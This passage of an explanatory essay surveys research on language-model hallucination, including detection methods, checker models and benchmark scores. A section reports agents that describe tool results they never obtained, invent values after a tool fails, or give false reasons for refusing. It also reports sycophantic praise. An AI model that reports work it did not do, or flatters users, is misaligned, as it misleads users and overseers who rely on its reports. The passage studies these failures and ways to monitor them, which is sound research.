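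These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a failure, so they are not the share of false statements. A model without search also has to cite exact sources from memory, which most users never ask it to do. The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from ten research replies, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two annotators agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

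Search mostly fixed the references but left many claims that the source didn't support. On the research questions, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Unsupported claims fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they often described a paper's details after seeing little more than its title and a summary. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopaedic sources, which are easier to read. That probably explains much of the gap between their rates of unsupported claims.

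The pattern fits the statistical argument about rare facts. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but a detail from its fourth section may appear nowhere else. If retrieval finds only the title, the model must supply the detail from memory, where it is least reliable.

A wrong citation also becomes part of the input for the model's next reply. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared in later ones. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on the law questions but fell on the programming questions, apparently because the programming follow-ups became narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

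Some assistants decide whether to search, and they may rely on the same unreliable signs of missing knowledge that they use to decide whether to decline a question. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, without long conversations, about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items and make up answers about the obscure ones. A model that searches only when a name seems unfamiliar could therefore fail to search for real but obscure subjects, where it needs to.

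A page the model has read may still lack the fact the user wants. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI agents, gave 16 models web pages with a missing price, author or publication date. Each page contained a plausible substitute, such as an old price or the name of a fact-checker. The models filled in the missing field in 70.7% of cases. When the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, that rate fell to 20.2%. The test ran once per model on 36 such pages, too few to rank the models, but the overall drop is large. In most of these cases, then, the models could detect that the fact was missing but left the field empty only when instructed to.

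Retrieval addresses the first premise of the common account by supplying facts that the model never learned. It does not address the second and third, because when a search finds nothing useful, the model still has to detect that it lacks the answer, and its training may have rewarded guessing.

### Asking the same question ten times

A developer can also look for guesses by asking the model the same question repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is good evidence that it didn't know the date. The check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA applies the same idea by comparing two answers.

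Simply counting different replies would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with one meaning. The semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues therefore groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program trained for this purpose. In its simplest version, the measure is

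semantic entropy = −Σ (n/N) × ln(n/N)

Here N is the number of answers, n is the number in one group, and the sum covers all the groups. The result is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread over more meanings.

Suppose a model answers each of four questions ten times.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (10) | 0 | Right |
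| What is the target of sotorasib? | KRAS G12C (5), KRAS G12D (3), EGFR (2) | 1.03 | Right half the time |
| When is a little-known person's birthday? | Ten different dates | 2.30 | At most one is right |
| How much of their brain do people use? | A tenth (10) | 0 | Wrong |

For sotorasib, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 to the entropy. If the system answers "I don't know" whenever the entropy is above 0.5, it blocks the invented birthday. It also withholds sotorasib's target, although the most common answer was right. It lets through the myth about the brain, which has the same entropy as the answer "Canberra".

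The method catches the invented birthday because a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so repeated sampling produces different answers. When a model has learned a common error, or strongly associates a person with the wrong city, its probability is concentrated on one answer and the samples mostly agree. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

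The researchers tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, on five sets of questions. They used models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and sampled ten answers per question. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a measure that treated differences in wording as uncertainty. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked GPT-4 those questions several times. Its answers varied more on the claims it had made up.

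Semantic entropy did less well in later tests. *BEACON* (2026) found that it had an AUROC of only 0.595 on the paper's own set of questions, compared with 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements. Both figures come from a paper promoting the combined detector, and a different mix of questions could account for much of the drop from the earlier 0.790. Still, a good result on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

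Grouping answers by meaning is also less clear-cut than the worked example suggests. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. Li and Du argue that sorting every answer into exactly one group makes the result depend on the order in which the software compares them, so they let an answer belong partly to several groups. Generating ten extra answers to every question also takes ten times the computing. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

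Better grouping can't help with an error that the model repeats every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on questions from the SQuAD collection.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four open models and two sets of questions.

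| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes did worse. By definition, these errors hardly vary from sample to sample, while correct answers vary a little, so the method can rate the errors as safer than correct answers and score below 0.5. The performance of the probe, which uses the model's internal state, dropped much less.

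Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between repeated answers became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Asking a question repeatedly would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes, at least within these families.

This safeguard acts on the second premise from outside the model. The surrounding software detects a sign of ignorance in the model's answers that the model itself doesn't use, and stops the reply. The rewards for guessing and for reassurance stay in place. The method may also miss sycophancy, because a user's false suggestion can push all ten answers in the same direction.

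### A second model as the checker

One model may not repeat the errors that another makes consistently. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and it consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They then ran the first model's answers through a second model and combined a probe of the second model's internal state with the original probe of the first model's. This raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

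The 9.6% figure is encouraging but probably understates how many errors the two models share. It includes only the questions on which Llama made the same error consistently, not those on which it did so only sometimes. Both models also come from the same generation of research and learned from much of the same public web, so both are likely to have picked up a widespread myth or an error in a much-copied article.

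Tan and colleagues recommend a larger checker from a different family, but their results suggest that size matters more. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as a checker raised this to 0.845, and adding a Qwen model of the same size raised it to 0.836. The AUROC reached 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.869 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In this test, choosing Llama over Qwen added about 0.01 to the AUROC, and choosing the much larger model in either family added more than 0.03.

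All these checkers needed access to the models' internal states, which users of commercial assistants don't have. Those users can instead have a second model verify an answer claim by claim. The program splits the answer into statements that can each be true or false, searches for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. HalluHard's judge does this by reading full texts, while SAFE, an older and widely used tool, reads only the short snippets that a search engine shows under each link. SAFE can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is deep inside the document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. It agreed with the human annotators on whether sources supported the research claims 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for HalluHard's judge.

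Claim-by-claim verification retrieves sources after the answer is written instead of before, so it depends on the same search results and is weakest on facts that few pages mention. It can still catch many errors, because checking whether a page contains a given statement is easier than writing a correct answer without sources.

A checker is less reliable when it has no evidence to consult. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built an early version of a monitor that only asked a language model whether another model's final answer was made up. The checking model also lacked the right answer, so its verdict was often a guess. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 stopped wrong answers and 39 stopped correct ones.

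The first premise therefore applies to the second model as well, because both models come from the same kind of pretraining. The fourth may also apply. If the checker shares the reward models' bias toward confident answers, it will be more likely to accept an invented answer that is well phrased.

### Work that agents report but did not do

Kaynar and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps. An agent opens a file or queries a database, reads the result, decides what to do next and finally reports to the user. The user may see only the report, where an invented result looks the same as a real one.

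Sometimes the agent never uses the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong results from 13 models and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs with no tool call, the model had written the tool request and its final answer in the same response. The surrounding software read the final answer first and ended the task before the tool could run. The answer gave the result the model expected the tool to return.

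This case illustrates the first premise unusually clearly. After a request for a file, the most plausible next text is the file's content. Much of the fault lay with the software, which could have stopped the model after the request and inserted the real content but did not. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool use.

In other cases the tool runs but fails. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool in each task fail in one of nine ways. Every task could still be solved by another route. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents reached the right result 45.6% of the time, reported the failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated wrong or unsupported values in the other 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 stated such values least often, in 5.5% of runs, and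 Llama 3.1 8B most often, in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 but stated such values in 19.0% of runs.

The kind of failure mattered more than the model. When the system denied access to a file, agents invented a result in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data without warning, they stated a wrong result in 38.3%. One agent received half of the rows, added them correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Calling this an invention is a little harsh, because the agent used real numbers and a person could easily have made the same mistake. Inventing a result after being denied access was less common but is more troubling, because a refusal by the operating system can't be mistaken for data.

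To reduce these errors, the researchers replaced the monitor's judgment with checks in ordinary code. The program looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and rejects the answer if none appear there. For sums, counts and averages, it repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. A language model judges only the remaining cases, mainly to see whether the answer addresses the right question. It also monitors the agent's steps after an error. The agent can revise a rejected answer once, which limits the harm from a mistaken rejection. With this monitor, correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and invented ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The improvement can't be attributed to the code alone, because the monitor's language model was stronger than any of the agents.

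These checks compare the answer with what the tools returned, so they miss what the tools left out. Repeating the revenue calculation on the same half of the rows would again give $32,000.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to a tool failure by giving it a single tool that never returned a usable value. The questions were about things such as the balance of a fictional bank account, so the model could not recall the answer or find it elsewhere. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a policy that didn't exist. The table covers 688 questions, 86 for each of eight kinds of failure.

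| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message (server failure or timeout) | 0% |
| "ok", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "ok", with garbled text as the value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model was honest whenever the tool reported an error. The agents in the other study were not, but they had longer tasks, several tools and a reason to keep trying. The highest figures in the table also need care, because Sethi and colleagues counted a reply as dishonest if it passed on the garbled text as the balance, and a user is unlikely to believe that the balance is "#Zx!!". Their overall rate of 14.10% therefore includes replies that aren't hallucinations in the sense of plausible falsehoods.

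One prompt addition required the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. It cut the rate of invented answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without a named way to report failure, only reduced the rate to 6.54%. Strict output rules had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, leading it to make up numbers for missing images. Every question in the test of the "OK" or "FAILED" line involved a failed tool, so the result doesn't show how often the line would make a model reject good data.

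The prompt line gives the model an approved alternative to answering, which binary grading does not. But it doesn't remove any tendency to answer regardless that the model learned in training. Without the line, the same model went back to 14.10% on the same questions. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine widely used frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for when a tool fails.

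## How often the models of late 2026 still invent answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains how it grades models with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place the question asks for, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

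The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produced the test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It measures how much models invent when they answer from memory, without search or documents. The researchers tell the models in the prompt that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. Few people give an assistant such an instruction in ordinary use. But the questions are much harder than those most people ask. A program wrote them from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many developers to make sure they were difficult enough.

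With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is an average with an error penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out right answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained. A model that gets 10 right and 18 wrong and abstains on 72 has a rate of 20%, although it made nearly twice as many errors. The wrong-answer share, i / (c + p + i + a), is closer to what most people would expect "hallucination rate" to mean. It equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly.

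None of these measures counts only hallucinations. A misconception copied from the training text is also an incorrect answer.

### Two versions of the test

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, they got about 39% and 49% of the questions wrong, respectively. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to its reliability. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than several newer models that beat it at most other tasks.

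In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1. The company removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*). Most models score lower on the new version, although they have not become worse.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers remove 20 questions that every model answers correctly, 40 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions remain. The net score falls to 25, while the hallucination rate stays at 50%. New and revised questions can change the hallucination rate too, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable. Scores can also shift slightly within the same version. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis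 (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers in its index, which slightly raised scores on the tests affected.

Memorised questions don't seem to explain the results on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on public and private questions across 86 models, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

### Two ways to get the same score

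A vendor's compilation of version 1.1 results lists Gemini 4 Argon at 48.3% accuracy with a 4.3% hallucination rate, which matches the rounded 4% that Artificial Analysis publishes. The same compilation lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.4% accuracy with a 70% hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting.

Argon failed to give a fully correct answer to 51.7% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, the share of those questions it answered wrongly, was 4.3%, so it gave wrong answers to 2.2% of all questions. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 70% on the 31.6% it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to 22.1% of all questions. Subtracting Fable 5.2's net score from its accuracy shows that it gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions. Dividing that by the 21% of questions it didn't get right gives a hallucination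 rate of about 57%, although rounding in the published figures means the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

| Model (version 1.1) | Right | Wrong | Partially right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 4.3% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 70% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |

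Fable 5.1 gives ten times as many wrong answers as Argon, but it also gets 20 percentage points more of the questions right, so their net scores are almost the same. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The next table scores the same answers with different penalties for errors.

| Error penalty | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
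| 0 | 48 | 68 | 79 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 67 |
| 3 | 42 | 2 | 43 |
| 9 | 28 | −131 | −29 |

For a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, either Claude model is a better choice than Argon. If one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, both Claude models would be worse than a program that always said "I don't know", but Argon would still be useful. This calculation assumes that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. They might well abstain more if the prompt stated a high penalty, as the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did.

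Argon's results are strong evidence against the second premise, that signs of ignorance can't reliably stop an answer. Among its correct and incorrect answers, only about 4.4% were incorrect. Even if Argon knew as much as Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, and would get 79% right when made to answer every question, abstaining at random would leave about a fifth of its answers wrong. Argon must therefore be able to tell which answers it is likely to get right, and its abstentions must depend on this. The premise described many earlier models well, but it isn't a general limit on language models.

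A low hallucination rate is not enough to establish such judgement. On version 1.1, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, the lowest after those of Google's much larger Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. If we assume for illustration that it got 5% of the questions right, it would have answered 7.6% wrongly and given no full answer to the other 87%. Its net score would be slightly below zero. When the original version launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%, so it gave more wrong answers (about 22%) than right ones.

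A program that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have placed it fourth at the launch.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI's models improved suddenly in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on the original version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The wrong-answer share therefore roughly halved, whatever the older model's accuracy.

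Most of this improvement came from abstaining rather than from knowing more. If GPT-5.6 Sol got 50% of the questions right, it got 46% wrong and gave a partial answer or none to 4%. GPT-6 Astra would then have got 54% right and 23.5% wrong, and given a partial answer or none to 22.5%. Wrong answers would have fallen by 22.5 points, and better knowledge could account for at most 4 of those points.

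GPT-5.6 Sol almost always gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, even though the prompt told it to abstain if unsure. GPT-5's rate was 81% when the same version of the test launched. The comparison is rough, because the effort settings and perhaps the grading differed, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's main models were gradually guessing less before GPT-6 Astra, despite a year of progress in other abilities.

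Anthropic's models improved in a different way. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from about 22% to 12%, while the share with a partial answer or none stayed at about 9%, so nearly all the improvement came from more right answers. If the two models ran at comparable settings, Fable 5.2 made fewer errors mainly because it could recall more facts, and it was still much more likely than Argon to guess when it lacked the answer.

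Google's models have moved up the ranking for low hallucination rates. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had high accuracy but tended to guess instead of abstaining, with a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, Google had the two models with the lowest rates. This comparison uses rankings because the scores from the two dates aren't comparable.

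The cause of these changes is unknown. Artificial Analysis describes the fall for GPT-6 Astra without explaining it, and the figures can't show whether it came from a new reward, different example answers or a separate check before the final reply. The three-way reward of Wei and colleagues would produce this pattern of more abstention with little change in knowledge, but so could other methods. The fall therefore doesn't confirm that OpenAI's earlier rewards caused the guessing.

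Some of the tests that developers compete on now penalise wrong answers, which was rare when Kalai and colleagues examined such tests in mid-2025. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Suppose the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest then scores 10 of the 15 points. If it also guesses on another tenth of the questions with a 30% chance of being right, it gains 0.3 points for accuracy but loses about 0.7 for hallucination. With a 60% chance, guessing would raise its total slightly.

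Other tests in the company's collection have moved in the same direction. Its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. The third premise's description of grading is therefore becoming outdated, though the index still gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination. Version 5 came out after GPT-6 Astra, so it can't have caused that model's improvement.

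### Retesting fifty published findings

AA-Omniscience covers short factual questions. Queen and Zou (2026), two Stanford researchers, took a wider view in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeating experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models. They used 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and compared its value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

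A claim counted as "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Twenty-two claims had expired, another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

The claim that models invent references is among the expired ones. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other recent models still invented them. In a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as at or near zero for the leading models. Calling the claim "expired" is a weaker conclusion, because a fifth of the original effect is still 11% if the measure is the share of invented works, and a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in particular models.

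This result fits the statistical account of pretraining, since the title of a typical article appears in many places. Hallucinations have diminished but still occur in niche fields, where facts are more likely to appear only once. Models no longer fail at counting letters, which also fits the account, because a better model could avoid those failures.

Invented package names fit the first premise less well. A package is ready-made software that programmers add to their own, and its name appears wherever people use it. Invented package names should therefore have become rare, as invented references did, but they have only become less common. The premise seems to identify which facts are hardest for a model to learn, but it can't predict every kind of error that will last.

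Of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception in the study, six had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Only one finding about flattery had become stronger, that a model's praise follows the user's stated preference. Press coverage gave more attention to flattery. Gubailovsky (2026) reported the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider under a headline that went further than these results, saying that AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more.

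This is bad for anyone who wants an honest opinion of a poem, but praise for a poem isn't usually a false statement of fact. The combination is consistent with the tests by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which recent models rarely gave up familiar facts under pressure but often approved of personal choices. It makes the fourth premise a weaker explanation of factual errors in the newest models, but the premise still largely explains reassurance about taste and judgement.

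Many published error rates describe outdated models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined more than 1,800 comparisons of language models and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the comparisons covered models at least a year old. Queen and Zou found that, within 15 months of publication, most of the claims they tested no longer held or had substantially weaker effects. Turner points to an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, released in 2024.

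The same caution applies to much of the evidence for the common explanation of why models invent answers, because it comes from experiments on small open models. These experiments can show that a reward or an internal signal has an effect, but not how often the latest commercial models make the resulting mistake.

### Why courts see more invented citations

The number of court cases involving citations fabricated by AI has risen steeply, even if the newest models rarely invent references. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 such cases in the US by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. By October, Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses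 of documents they never received*, put the number of court cases with sanctions at more than 2,000. Both are secondary reports, and their counts may cover different courts, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth over the summer.

Scientific papers have the same problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, after a sharp rise that followed the spread of language models. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. The rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines,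 researchers warn*.

These counts don't contradict the retest, because they depend on how many people use the models as well as on how often the models fail:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share with an invented citation that nobody removes × share that somebody detects and records

The number of court filings with invented citations can rise even as models get much better, if lawyers use AI for many more filings. In a made-up example, lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, and 5% of them, or 500, contain an invented citation that nobody removes. The next year they write 200,000 and the share drops to 1%, which is 2,000 filings. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the number found even if nothing else changed.

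The sources also cover different periods. The tracker's count ends in June 2026, while the newest models in the retest came out as late as September. The audit's estimate is for 2025, and authors may have written some of those papers a year or more before publication. Many people also use free or older models instead of the top-ranked ones.

The choice of tool can make as much difference as the choice of model. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He concluded from this test and earlier studies that, compared with chatbots, such tools almost never invent references. The tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining errors are small mistakes in the details of references, and citations of real papers for claims those papers don't support.

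The second kind of error is harder to notice, and none of the counts of nonexistent works include it. In HalluHard, it remained common even when models could search the web. The retest's finding about references therefore shouldn't be generalized to all citations.

The court records and audits do not show whether a given assistant has become more or less likely to invent a case, because nobody has published how many filings were written with each model, including those without errors. The retest is better evidence of the rate of invention, while the court records are better evidence of the harm done. Those records suggest that growing use has so far outweighed any improvement in the models.

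### Whether some invention is unavoidable

Argon's wrong-answer share of 2.2% shows that language models don't have to invent answers often, contrary to one common reading of the impossibility proofs. It doesn't contradict the proofs themselves, which either set no failure rate or apply only to calibrated models, meaning those that answer as their training text would. Argon no longer does so, because it withholds a full answer to half of the questions.

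Part of the remaining 2.2% may reflect problems with the questions rather than model errors. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and faulty questions in the original version, but the revised set may still contain some. At error rates this low, someone has to check the individual answers to tell the model's mistakes from flaws in the test.

Even a low error rate adds up over a longer answer. Of the questions Argon answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got 4.4% wrong. If each claim in a report had the same chance of being wrong, a report with 20 independent claims would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one error. Most claims in everyday reports are easier than questions chosen to defeat leading models, so the real chance should be lower. But claims in a report aren't independent, because one early mistake can lead to others.

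The number of right answers Argon loses through its caution is harder to estimate. It could be forced to answer the questions on which it gave neither a fully correct nor an incorrect answer. If only about one in eleven of these further answers were right, as with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, this would add about 4.5 points of right answers and 45 points of wrong ones, so Argon's caution would lose very few right answers. If half were right, the loss would be nearly 25 points. Asking Argon the same questions with an instruction always to guess would show the actual loss.
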